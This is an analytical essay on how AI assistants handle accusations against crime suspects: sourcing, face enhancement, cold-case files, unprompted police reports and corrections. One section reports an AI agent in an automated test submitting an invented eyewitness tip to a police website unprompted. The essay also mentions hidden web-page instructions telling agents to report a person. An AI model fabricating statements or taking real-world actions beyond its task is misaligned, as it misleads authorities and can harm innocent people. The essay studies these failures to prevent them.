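The Justice Department cleared Richard Jewell on October 26, 1996, after almost three months. Time's *The Strange Saga of Richard Jewell* reports that the department's letter told him he was "not considered a target" and that this would not change "barring any newly discovered evidence". At a hearing in 1997, the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Crime announced that the FBI's director no longer doubted Jewell's innocence. The Clinton Library's *Olympic Park Bombing* notes that the police later arrested Eric Rudolph,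 who received multiple life sentences.

### How often does the cited page support the answer?

The best-known test of assistants' sourcing is a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Major factual errors appeared in 20%, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

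EBU (2025) called the problem systemic and not tied to any one assistant, but sourcing varied greatly between assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the others had them in fewer than 25%. The 45% figure includes problems such as missing context, so it is not an error rate for accusations. All four products have also changed since the study.

Newer research suggests that users shouldn't judge an answer by how many links it has. In a February 2026 test of six chatbots on BBC news, GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across all six, Suzgun and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between citing pages and being correct.

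They also sorted the chatbots' 1,497 errors by type. In 67, the chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization. In 27, it mixed up dates or gave outdated information, and in 23, it lost or misused a qualifier, such as "proposed" in a report about a proposed law. Errors like these can lead a chatbot to describe a witness as a suspect or an arrest as a conviction. These three types affected just under 1% of the 12,600 answers, though the use of multiple-choice questions probably kept that share low.

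Google's AI Overviews on health questions cited 8.5 sources on average, yet about a fifth of the overviews contained inaccurate or misleading information, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The cited pages supported a smaller share of the overviews' statements when the question was more complex. A question about a suspect can become complex if police arrest him, release him and arrest him again.

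### Stig Engström: an official naming that did not last

On June 10, 2020, the Swedish chief prosecutor Krister Petersson named Stig Engström, a graphic designer who had worked near the scene, as the prime suspect in Palme's murder. Petersson closed the investigation because Engström had died two decades earlier and could not be prosecuted. He thought the evidence would have been enough to hold Engström in custody in 1986, which is a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

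Some news coverage went further. Bloomberg's *Who killed Olof Palme?* (2020) opened with the claim that Swedes had "just learned who killed" their former prime minister. GIJN's *How They Did It*, about a journalist who named Engström two years before Petersson did, refers to "solving the mystery" in its subtitle.

In 2025 a journalist asked prosecutors to reopen the case and run new DNA tests on Palme's coat. The request led another prosecutor to review the evidence against Engström. Åklagarmyndigheten's *Translation of a Decision in a Review Case* (2025) reports the decision of December 18 that the evidence was not sufficient to identify him as the killer. Palme's widow had identified Christer Pettersson, who did not look like Engström and whom an appeal court acquitted in 1989. A witness had seen the gunman waiting on the corner for some time, which also did not fit the case against Engström.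 Nobody had explained how Engström could have got the weapon or known where the Palmes would be, or why he would have wanted to kill the prime minister.

The investigation stays closed, but now because prosecutors cannot prove who did it on the available evidence. The review did not declare Engström innocent. An accurate answer to "Who killed Olof Palme?" is therefore that nobody knows for certain, that a prosecutor named Engström as the prime suspect in 2020, and that a 2025 review found the evidence against him insufficient.

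An assistant could easily miss the review. The 2020 announcement is an official page, and it doesn't show that prosecutors have since changed their position. Articles from the week of the announcement probably far outnumber those about the review. The assistant should look for the latest decision by the authority that made the accusation, and trust it over any number of older pages.

### The Bondi suspect's namesake

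A name supplied by an official can still lead people to the wrong person. On the evening of the Bondi Beach shooting, Australia's public broadcaster ABC named one of the alleged gunmen, citing an anonymous official. People searched Facebook for the name and found a different man in Sydney with the same first and last names, according to EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*. They shared a photograph of him in a Pakistan cricket shirt, which AAP FactCheck's *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters* traced to a 2019 profile post.

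The man in the photograph, who was misidentified as the Bondi shooter, received death threats and was afraid to leave his home. His relatives in Pakistan got alarmed phone calls, and he asked the Pakistani consulate to publish a video of him explaining the mistake, according to Arab News' *‘Terrified’ Sydney man misidentified as Bondi shooter turns to Pakistan consulate* (2025).

ABC's report gave the suspect's name correctly, but people then matched it to the wrong man's face. An assistant can make the same mistake when it combines pages that share a name. Age and suburb could have distinguished the two men in this case. The namesake was 30 and the suspect 24, according to The Independent's *Pakistani-origin man speaks out after being falsely identified as Bondi Beach gunman*, and they lived in different suburbs.

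The assistant should add information from another page only if that page matches details that officials have published about the suspect, such as age and home town. If the police have announced the arrest of "Corin Tasker, 34, of Port Ellery", a profile of a plumber called Corin Tasker that gives no age or town isn't good enough. The assistant can still report the arrest, but it should leave out the plumber's photograph, employer and family. It should also include the published age and town, so that readers are less likely to suspect the plumber.

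### A bad answer and a better one

Suppose that police have arrested Tasker and named him in a statement, but prosecutors have not charged him. A user asks who burned down the boatyard. A bad answer might read:

> Corin Tasker, a disgruntled former employee, burned down the Port Ellery boatyard, killing the night watchman. He allegedly wanted revenge for his sacking.

A better answer, with a link to the statement, would be:

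> No court has decided who set the fire. Police arrested Corin Tasker, 34, of Port Ellery on March 3 on suspicion of arson and murder, according to a statement by the police chief that day. As of March 6, prosecutors had not charged him. His lawyer says he was at home that night. Police have not said what evidence they have or whether they suspect anyone else.

The better answer starts with what nobody yet knows, because many users won't read to the end. It attributes the arrest to the police chief, and its two dates show a reader who returns in April that it may be out of date. It also reports Tasker's denial. If the assistant finds no response from him, it should say so, but not write that he "did not comment", which implies somebody asked him.

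The better answer also leaves out "disgruntled" and "revenge". The assistant can't know whether Tasker was disgruntled, and "revenge" gives him a motive for something he may not have done. His sacking is a fact, but mentioning it next to his arrest can also suggest a motive. The assistant should mention it only if the police have connected it with the case, and should then attribute the connection to them.

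The better answer is about three times as long as the bad one, which is a problem for phone notifications and spoken replies. If there isn't room for Tasker's legal status, the assistant should drop his name. "Police arrest man, 34, over boatyard fire" is short and accurate. In a country where newspapers normally don't name suspects until they are charged, the full answer should omit his name too.

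### Does "allegedly" protect anyone?

Writers use "allegedly" to avoid stating an accusation as fact, but the word leaves out who is making it, which could be a prosecutor or a stranger on a forum. "Prosecutors allege" is better because readers can judge the source. According to the press freedom group RCFP, the Atlanta paper called Jewell "the man who investigators believe may have planted the pipe bomb", which attributed the suspicion to investigators without identifying them.

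Experiments suggest that hedges affect how guilty readers think the writer believes the suspect is more than how guilty readers themselves believe he is. In *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*, Kreiss, Franke and Degen (2019) had students read short crime stories and retell them from memory. Other students retold those versions, and so on for five rounds. More than 4,500 people then each rated one story. Where the original evidence was weak, readers of more heavily hedged versions thought the author was less convinced of the suspect's guilt, but their own belief in his guilt was not clearly lower.

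Plain information about the evidence had a much clearer effect. Half of the original stories ended with police saying that the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to the suspects' guilt, and the other half ended with police warning against rushed conclusions. Readers who saw the warning rated the suspects' guilt about 17 points lower on a 100-point scale than readers who saw the other ending. An assistant would therefore probably help Tasker more by telling users that "police have not said what evidence they have" than by adding "allegedly".

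*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020) supports the same conclusion with a larger collection of real news. Readers rated 1,821 short American crime stories, all full of words like "alleged", "suspect" and "accused". They still leaned towards guilt, and few thought guilt was very unlikely. When they marked the words that had influenced them, they picked hedges more often to explain the author's view than their own.

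The study did not test the same stories without hedges, so it can't show that hedges have no effect. Leaning towards guilt may also be reasonable, since many arrests end in conviction. Hedging can work in other settings. For example, people find a headline less believable if it reports what someone "believes" rather than "knows".

Hedges may not help the speaker much either. *We Might Be Wrong* (2019) found no clear evidence that phrases such as "I suspect that" protected the reputations of people who made unlikely claims.

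Hedges also tend to disappear when people pass a story on. In one story that Kreiss, Franke and Degen used, two boys were "allegedly" responsible for smashing beehives. After five retellings, one version had lost "allegedly" but kept "arrested": "A 12 and 13 year old were arrested for destroying a beehive". An assistant should put the legal status in the main verb, where a user is less likely to drop it when repeating the answer.

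## May an assistant work out a name itself, or send one to the police?

A sourcing requirement is little help when no source names anyone. Suppose the boatyard fire in Port Ellery is still unsolved after ten years, and the night watchman's sister uploads the 4,000-page police file to an assistant and asks, "Who killed my brother?" If the assistant names someone, it is making the accusation itself, even if every fact behind it comes from the file.

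### What an assistant can find in a case file

She has good reason to ask, because detectives move on to other cases and few relatives can read page 3,100 and remember what a witness said on page 40. Defence lawyers and journalists have the same problem, often with a deadline. The California Innocence Project, which works to free people it believes were wrongly convicted, has used a legal assistant built on GPT-4 to look for inconsistencies in witness statements. In England, Avon and Somerset Police tested an AI tool called Söze on the evidence from 27 complex cases. Söze got through it in 30 hours, work that by one estimate would have taken a person up to 81 years, but those figures don't measure how much it missed.

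Much of this work doesn't require naming anyone. Thomas Hargrove, a retired American journalist, wrote a program that sorts murders by place, method and type of victim and looks for groups in which unusually few are solved. In 2010 he warned the police in Gary, Indiana, that the program had found a cluster of unsolved killings of women there, but they did not act. Four years later police arrested Darren Vann, who led them to six bodies in the city and eventually pleaded guilty to seven murders. Prosecutors didn't charge him with the killings in Hargrove's cluster, so the program may not have detected Vann. But it had given detectives a reason to look for a serial killer without accusing anybody.

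The Zodiac killer, who murdered at least five people in California in the late 1960s, sent newspapers several coded messages. In 2020, three amateurs used software to solve one that had gone unsolved for 51 years. The message was a taunt and contained no name, and the three published only its text.

An assistant could help the watchman's sister in the same way. It might find that two witnesses saw the same van at different times, or that the laboratory tested only one of two fuel cans. She can check each finding against the page it came from and take it to a cold-case unit, which could test the second fuel can.

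### Why careful reasoning can end at the wrong person

Suppose the assistant goes further and infers that the arsonist came by boat, because someone cut the fence on the water side. It compares the tide tables with the harbour's mooring records and finds that only one boat could have got out between one and two that morning. The boat belongs to Orrin Caskey, a retired ferryman nobody has ever suspected.

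This conclusion depends on five things being true: the fire started in that hour, the arsonist came by water, the boat came from this harbour, the mooring records are complete, and Caskey was aboard. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Each would have to be about 99.8% likely for the conclusion to reach 99%. The argument naming Caskey would still be fluent and look like good detective work, and a grieving reader is unlikely to multiply the probabilities.

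The file is also biased, because detectives collect the most evidence about the people they already suspect. An assistant that looks for the person who best fits the file may only repeat the detectives' theory, and the real arsonist may not appear in the file at all.

A better answer gives her the evidence and its gaps without announcing a culprit:

> The file doesn't establish who set the fire. If the arsonist came by boat (page 212), the tide tables suggest that only one boat in the harbour could have got out. But the mooring log has no entries for two nights that week (page 877), and nothing shows who was aboard any of the boats. A cold-case detective could ask the harbour office for the missing pages.

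She can find out from the log whose boat it was, so this doesn't hide Caskey from her. It gives her the clue along with its weak points and suggests something to do other than knocking on his door. If she asks whether Caskey did it, the assistant should answer that the file has no evidence placing him on the boat. It should not put a percentage on his guilt, because that would also be a way of accusing him.

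A defence lawyer needs more than this. American defendants may try to show that someone else committed the crime, so Corin Tasker's lawyer might ask for everything in the file that points to Edda Vollmer. The assistant can collect it, with page numbers, along with everything that points away from her. The lawyer then decides whether to accuse her in court, where a judge can stop him and her side can be heard.

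The assistant usually can't verify that a user is a lawyer or a sister, and somebody with a grudge against Caskey could claim to be either. A rule about what the answer may contain is therefore more reliable than one about who is asking. Under such a rule, the assistant may analyse the evidence in any user's own file, but it may not give a verdict on a living private person.

### Old crimes, living suspects

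The case against naming is much weaker when everyone involved died long ago. An assistant can discuss the Jack the Ripper suspects as freely as historians do. It can also explain why detectives suspected Arthur Leigh Allen, the only man the police publicly named as a Zodiac suspect, and point out that his fingerprints and handwriting did not match the evidence. Allen died in 1992 without being charged. Repeating the theory along with its weaknesses adds almost nothing to what thousands of people have already written.

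Naming a new suspect is riskier, even if he is dead, because his children may be alive and nobody has tested the theory. In one letter the Zodiac wrote "My name is" followed by thirteen symbols. Late in 2025 an amateur investigator announced that he had used AI to find a name that fits them, that of a man who had died decades earlier. But a great many names fit thirteen symbols, and there isn't a longer text in the same code to test them on. An assistant can show this by producing ten other names that fit just as well, preferably invented ones.

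An old crime isn't necessarily safe to speculate about. The Golden State Killer committed his murders in California in the 1970s and 1980s, and Joseph DeAngelo was 72 when police arrested him for them in 2018. A year earlier, investigators on the same case had followed a rare genetic marker to a 73-year-old man in an Oregon care home. They obtained a court order for a sample of his DNA, which cleared him. Their evidence was real, but it had led them to the wrong man, and he was spared a public accusation because they tested his DNA before anyone published their suspicion.

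An assistant can't take a DNA sample to check a suspicion. If someone could plausibly still be alive, the assistant should treat him as living and leave any new suspicion for investigators to test.

### Faces that nobody photographed

Users also ask assistants to enhance photographs. After Charlie Kirk's killing, the FBI published blurry pictures of the man it was looking for, and people used Grok and other AI tools to sharpen them. The enhanced pictures showed a different face, so anyone who relied on them was looking for the wrong man. CBS News described one that made him look much older than Tyler Robinson, the 22-year-old whom officials later named. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted an enhanced picture, then warned that AI appeared to have distorted it.

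On January 7, 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos. People on X asked Grok to remove it, and Grok filled in the rest of his face. *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (Duke, 2026) traces the fake pictures to screenshots of one of these videos. Someone posted an unmasked version on Facebook and told readers to call the Minneapolis police immediately if they could identify the agent.

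Posts also named the agent as "Steve Grove". In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) found that a Steven Grove who resembles the man in the pictures owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and had never been to Minnesota. Grove told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair, according to Gizmodo. Strangers flooded his Facebook page with messages. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

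It isn't clear whether Grok's picture led people to Grove or the name came first. Tuquero could not establish which accounts first shared the pictures, and both the face and the name were circulating within about a day of the shooting. Gizmodo suggests that the name may have come from a different Steve Grove, the chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which had to announce that it had no known connection with the agent. If the name came first, people who looked it up would have found a man who happened to resemble the picture, and the resemblance would have seemed to confirm the name.

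### Why a generated face is not evidence

A camera can't record a nose and mouth hidden by a mask, so an image model fills the gap with features that usually appeared alongside the visible ones in its training images. An expert quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) warned that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details. The AI images of the agent that circulated after the Minneapolis shooting differed from each other, and some showed him smiling.

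Probability theory makes the point exact. Suppose the tool works only from the video and its general knowledge of faces. Then, for any person A,

P(the agent is A | video and generated face) = P(the agent is A | video).

The generated face adds no evidence about who was behind the mask beyond what the video already contains, because anyone with the video and the same tool could have produced it, whoever the masked person was. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory, which implies that processing a recording can't add information about what was recorded.

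Software that combines many frames of a video, however, can reveal real detail, because each frame is a separate measurement. A model trained on the agent's photograph might also partly reproduce his real face, but nobody looking at the result could tell which parts were real and which were invented.

A generated face can match a pixelated image perfectly and still be wrong. In 2020, PULSE, a research tool that turns coarse images into sharp ones, turned a heavily pixelated portrait of Barack Obama into a white man. PULSE searches for a realistic face that would look like the pixelated image if it were pixelated too, and a huge number of faces meet that condition.

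An assistant can therefore brighten or crop a picture of a suspect, or describe his jacket. It should refuse to fill in a hidden or blurred face when the picture is connected with a crime. Labeling the result "AI-generated" isn't enough, because people crop labels off.

### How reporters found the agent's name

Reporters identified the agent without using his face. The homeland security secretary and the vice president both mentioned that a car had dragged him the previous June, and the details matched a federal court filing that named an officer. Several newspapers published the name, although the government refused to confirm it.

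An assistant could have made the same match in seconds and would have reached the same name as the newspapers. This case is difficult for a ban on working out names, because the public has a strong interest in knowing who used deadly force on its behalf. But the newspapers had editors who could weigh the match, call the department and take responsibility for publishing. Once they published, assistants could give the name under the exception for officials accused of misconduct. Waiting for the newspapers delayed users by about a day, whereas a wrong match would have exposed another officer to the kind of attention Grove got.

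### What a match in a million faces is worth

Even a genuine photograph can mislead people if they compare it with enough faces. Face recognition software compares a picture with a database and reports every face that is similar enough. Its false match rate is the chance that it wrongly reports a particular stranger. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of a million faces should return about ten strangers. Even if the right person is in the database and the software always finds him, only about one match in eleven is correct.

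| Faces in the database | Strangers matched, on average | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If there is only an even chance that the right person is in the database, the share of matches that are correct falls to about one in 21 for a million faces. For 99% of matches to be correct in a database of that size, the false match rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

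These figures treat all matches alike, but real systems rank them. With a sharp, well-lit photograph, the right person will usually rank first, so the top match is much better evidence than the table implies. The ranking is less reliable when the picture comes from a poor security camera, as a suspect's often does. The reasoning behind the table also applies to crowds searching by eye. Thousands of people comparing the FBI's pictures with every face they could find online were almost certain to find a lookalike such as Sunil Tripathi.

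In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry video of a shoplifter. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. Detectives can check for an alibi before they act on a match, but a user who gets a name from an assistant may post it without checking.

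### What developers forbid

Developers have mostly kept their assistants from identifying people by their faces. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4's image-reading version to refuse requests to identify people in photographs. In 2024 Anthropic's published instructions required its Claude chatbots to act as if they were "completely face blind", describing people but not recognizing them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibit building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned compiling such databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security footage.

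Rules against recognizing faces would not have stopped the Minneapolis pictures, because Grok invented a face and people, not Grok, did the recognizing. Developers need a separate rule against inventing faces.

Under its 2024 instructions, Claude could still use a name that appeared in the picture, for instance in a caption. That is sensible for a conference badge, but in a criminal case a caption needs the same checks as any other accusation, because the posts that accused Michael Mallinson and the Brown student also put a name beside a photograph.

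### The Philadelphia tip

An agent can send an accusation directly to the police. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several kinds of action that Anthropic's models should not have taken.

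No user had asked about the murder. Claude was in an automated test, "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one page described the murder and had a tip form. Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and mentioned the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a killer. Claude also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

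The tip accused nobody, and detectives never received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Police have not explained why it was marked as spam, and ABC News notes that they haven't disclosed which murder it concerned. The tip would have been hard to act on because it had no name, no contact details and no real description. A tip with an invented car or neighbour could have wasted days of detectives' time or led them to an innocent person.

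Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say Anthropic told them about it on October 7, although Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, and Anthropic took only nine or ten more days to tell them. If the tip had named someone, even those days would have mattered, because a phone call on the day Anthropic found it could have stopped detectives from pursuing that person.

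### What would have prevented it

Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but by Anthropic's account they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions leaves out whatever its writer didn't foresee, and the writer of this one probably didn't expect a random web page to be part of a murder investigation.

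Claude's tip contained no name, so neither a rule against naming suspects nor a sourcing requirement for names would have made a difference. The rule that fits is that an agent must not send information to the police, a court or an emergency service unless a person has supplied the facts and approved the message. Nobody had done either for Claude's tip.

The safest way to test an agent is to make it impossible for it to send anything. Developers can run it on copies of web pages, or behind software that blocks every submission they haven't specifically allowed. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It also built tools that, when tested, blocked every case in its report, and acknowledged that training alone isn't yet enough.

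Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That doesn't describe the tip, because Claude faced no obstacle. Anthropic's tentative view is that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, training Claude to give up sooner won't prevent another false tip. Claude also has to learn that an example counts as a real statement when it is typed into a real form. In another incident that Fortune mentions, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

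Claude's constitution partly addresses this. It says that even if Claude suspects a test, it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted by cheema in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). We don't know whether Haiku 4.5 suspected a test that night. But in Anthropic's audits of a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior. A developer can't rely on a model to guess correctly which websites are real.

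Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organization that studies AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent checks. The police could do some of the checking for false tips if agents had to identify themselves when they fill in a form.

### Sending a tip for a user

None of this means that an assistant should refuse to help a witness. The Reddit user who noticed a grey Nissan near Brown University had useful information, and somebody like him might want help with describing what he saw or finding the right form. Suppose a Port Ellery resident tells an assistant, "I saw Vollmer's van at the yard that night, everyone knows she did it. Tell the police." The assistant should ask what he actually saw, and it might then draft this:

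> At about 1:40am I saw a white van with a ladder on its roof by the east gate. I did not see the driver or read the number plate. I think the van belongs to Edda Vollmer because she drives one like it.

The draft names Vollmer, which is acceptable here because the police can check her van in private and need to know why the witness thought of her. The draft leaves out "everyone knows she did it" because he didn't see that. The assistant must not add details to make the account more convincing, and it should send the tip only after he has read the final text and told it to. If the form allows anonymous tips, he should decide whether to give his name.

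Requiring his approval also protects against instructions hidden in web pages. Someone could plant one in a forum thread telling any agent that reads it to report Vollmer. If the agent has to show its user each message before sending it, he has a chance to notice the report.

The assistant should refuse if the user admits that the story is invented, or wants to send it twenty times under different names. It should also be careful with its own theories. If a thousand people ask about the fire and the assistant helps each of them report Orrin Caskey's boat, the police receive a thousand tips that all rest on one piece of reasoning. A user can still send the tide-table argument, but the message should include a note that an AI produced the argument and from which records, so that detectives who get several such messages know to count them as one.

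### Reporting a crime without being asked

An assistant might also come across apparent evidence of a murder while doing something else, such as sorting a user's files. In Anthropic's experiments in 2025, some Claude models tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly noted that, as far as they could tell, this had happened only in research.

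Many people would want an assistant to tell someone if it really had found a murderer, but it would often be wrong. Suppose a million users upload material about violent crime, and 100 of them have evidence of a killing that the police don't know about. The rest are novelists, students, lawyers and relatives. An assistant that recognizes all 100 real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other users would report about 1,000 innocent people. About one report in eleven would be right, the same proportion as in the search of a million faces.

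Before anyone calls the police about an alarming conversation, a person at the company can read it and may recognize that it comes from a novel. In August 2025, OpenAI described such a process for threats of serious violence. Human reviewers decide whether the danger to others is imminent, and if it is, the company may inform the police. An old murder is rarely urgent, so someone usually has time to read the file first.

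## What is owed after a wrong or outdated accusation?

Even a careful assistant will sometimes name the wrong person, and an accurate answer about a suspect can become misleading when the case changes. What the company owes the person depends on which of these has happened.

### Wrong at the time, or wrong since

Suppose an assistant falsely told users that Piers Lanyon, the reporter who covered the Port Ellery boatyard fire, had set it. Lanyon wants the assistant to stop repeating the accusation, and he wants the people who read it to learn that it had no basis.

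Corin Tasker, by contrast, complained about a report that was correct when the assistant made it. Prosecutors had charged him with murder, as the assistant said, but they dropped the charge six months later. From then on, "Tasker faces a murder charge" is false, and even "Prosecutors charged Tasker with murder" is misleading unless the assistant adds that they dropped the charge.

The right update depends on how the case ended. If prosecutors dropped the charge, the assistant should give any reason they published, because running short of evidence is different from finding the real arsonist. If a jury acquitted Tasker, the assistant should report the acquittal without hinting that he may have done it anyway. If an appeal court overturned his conviction, the assistant also has to check whether he faces a retrial.

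American law protects an old newspaper article better than it is likely to protect an AI assistant's new answer. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), a Connecticut woman sued over reports of her arrest that stayed online after prosecutors dropped the case and the state erased the record. A federal appeals court ruled against her. The police had arrested her, so the articles were still true. But an assistant writes a new answer each time. If it says in October that Tasker "faces" a charge that prosecutors dropped in September, the answer is already false when the assistant writes it.

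### Corrections, updates and archives

Newspapers usually correct an online article and add a note explaining what was wrong. When a case develops, they may update the old story or publish a new one, but the original can still do harm. Nieman Lab reports that people have begged the Associated Press for years to remove stories from its archives. Many had been arrested for minor drug offences, and the stories were keeping them from getting jobs or renting apartments. Some stories still turned up in Google searches 10 or 15 years later, even when the person was never convicted.

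The Plain Dealer in Cleveland began considering requests to remove stories in 2018. In 2021 the Boston Globe started Fresh Start, which lets people ask a staff committee to review old coverage of them. The committee can add an update, remove the person's name or keep the story out of search results. It is more reluctant to change stories about serious crimes or public figures, so Tasker could probably expect an update at most.

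For an innocent man who was arrested, updating the stories may also be a better remedy than deleting them. If newspapers deleted every story about his arrest, nobody could later ask why the police had held him. Removing a name makes more sense for a shoplifting case from 15 years ago, which the public has little reason to look up.

An assistant can undo a newspaper's decision to remove a person's name from its archive. If its model was trained on the Globe's archive before the committee removed the name, the assistant may still connect that person with the crime.

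### What the law offers a publisher that corrects

Many American states have retraction statutes, which reduce the damages a publisher may have to pay if it corrects a false statement promptly. In California, a person falsely accused by a news publication has 20 days after learning of the statement to demand a correction. If the publication corrects it within three weeks, about as conspicuously as the original statement, the person can recover only proven financial losses. In Texas, a proper correction rules out punitive damages unless the publisher acted with actual malice. To qualify, the correction must be likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original.

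California's statute covers news publications and broadcasters, so an AI company may not qualify. But the Georgia judge in Mark Walters' case against OpenAI applied a similar rule.

The Texas wording would suit assistants well. A correction on a company's website would reach hardly any of the users who had read that Lanyon was an arsonist, so the company would have to contact those users to benefit from the law. Companies already have a reason not to ignore complaints, as the Starbuck and Keene cases show. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), an article by two lawyers, predicts that courts will treat inaction after a complaint as evidence of reckless disregard. A retraction statute would also reward companies for acting quickly.

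### Why an assistant can't just print a correction

A newspaper knows what it printed about Lanyon, but an AI company first has to find out what its assistant tells people. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) compares a language model with a lookup table. Someone could test every entry in the table and edit the wrong ones, but nobody can test every question that might lead a model to the accusation. A model accepts any text, a small change in wording can produce a different answer, and its output is partly random. A filter on questions containing Lanyon's name would also miss questions that leave the name out, such as "Who burned down the boatyard?"

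The company also has to find out where the accusation comes from. The source may be the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), a page the assistant retrieved, or both. To check, engineers can ask the same questions with web search on and off. If the accusation appears only with search on, they should look at the pages the assistant found.

Blocking a bad page is quick, but it may not be enough if other sites have copied the claim. If the page is later corrected, the assistant would miss the correction. If the page never contained the accusation, as James Keene alleges of the Wikipedia page that Google cited, the error lies in the summary, and blocking the page won't fix it.

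When someone asks OpenAI for a correction, the company can also prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information whenever a user asks about that person. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes this among other measures. It summarizes an inquiry in which the federal regulator and three provincial ones examined the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, along with changes OpenAI made during the inquiry.

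A search would probably help Lanyon, because the web contains his articles and no accusation against him. It could hurt Edda Vollmer, the yard's owner, by finding the forum thread that accuses her. For Tasker, the assistant would have to look specifically for news that prosecutors had dropped the charge.

OpenAI's tests support using search for ordinary facts. When GPT-5 Thinking wrote biographies of notable people, its hallucination rate was 1.0% with search and 3.7% without, according to figures reproduced by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Private people are harder to look up than the notable people in these tests. OpenAI also told the regulators that it had no way to measure whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would disclose opinions or rumours about individuals.

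### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late 2024, users discovered that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a message made ChatGPT report an error and end the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that even asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had this effect. Other names that triggered the error included Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

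In 2023 ChatGPT invented a claim that Turley had sexually harassed someone on a trip that never happened, and it cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. He later called it "chilling" that the program could falsely accuse academics and then effectively erase them.

The block on Turley's name also kept ChatGPT from telling anyone that the accusation was false. A user who read the claim in 2023 and came back to check it would have got an error message, which could easily look like a cover-up. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit conspiracy forum.

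One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used "David Mayer" as an alias. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports that the professor's travel plans fell through, banks froze his transactions and he had trouble with academic correspondence. These problems continued until he died in 2023, aged 94.

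OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, but would not say whether this was related to the professor. It fixed the problem within days, but ChatGPT still couldn't say several of the other names, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

The block affected everyone named David Mayer, whichever one it was meant for. A teacher couldn't paste in a class list that included a David Mayer, and a recruiter couldn't ask ChatGPT to summarize a David Mayer's application. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that such blocks are an easy way to avoid legal threats but can't work on a large scale. It would instead hold users responsible if they publish false answers without checking them. That would not help Lanyon if thousands of people read the accusation privately and nobody published it.

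According to the Canadian inquiry, when OpenAI receives a correction request, it tries to verify that the information concerns the person asking. It then checks whether the model produces the disputed statement and may train the model further to correct it. If that fails, OpenAI adds the name or other details to a blocklist and filters both questions and answers for them.

If many people share a name, OpenAI may be unable to tell which of them the information is about, and then it neither corrects nor blocks the information. A falsely accused John Smith may therefore get no help. Blocking a rarer name also affects the few other people who have it. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often it can match a request to a person.

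When an accusation is false, the company could often avoid this problem by checking the claim instead of the complainant's identity. If no adequate source supports the claim that any John Smith set the Port Ellery fire, the company doesn't need to know which John Smith complained. It can stop the assistant from making that claim and leave its other answers about people called John Smith unchanged.

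OpenAI has since developed a way to block a single detail about a public figure while allowing other information about them. A reporter like Lanyon needs this as much as a public figure does. But a filter that looks for his name near the word "arson" would also block "police say Lanyon had nothing to do with the arson", so the filter has to judge what the sentence means.

### Can a model forget an accusation?

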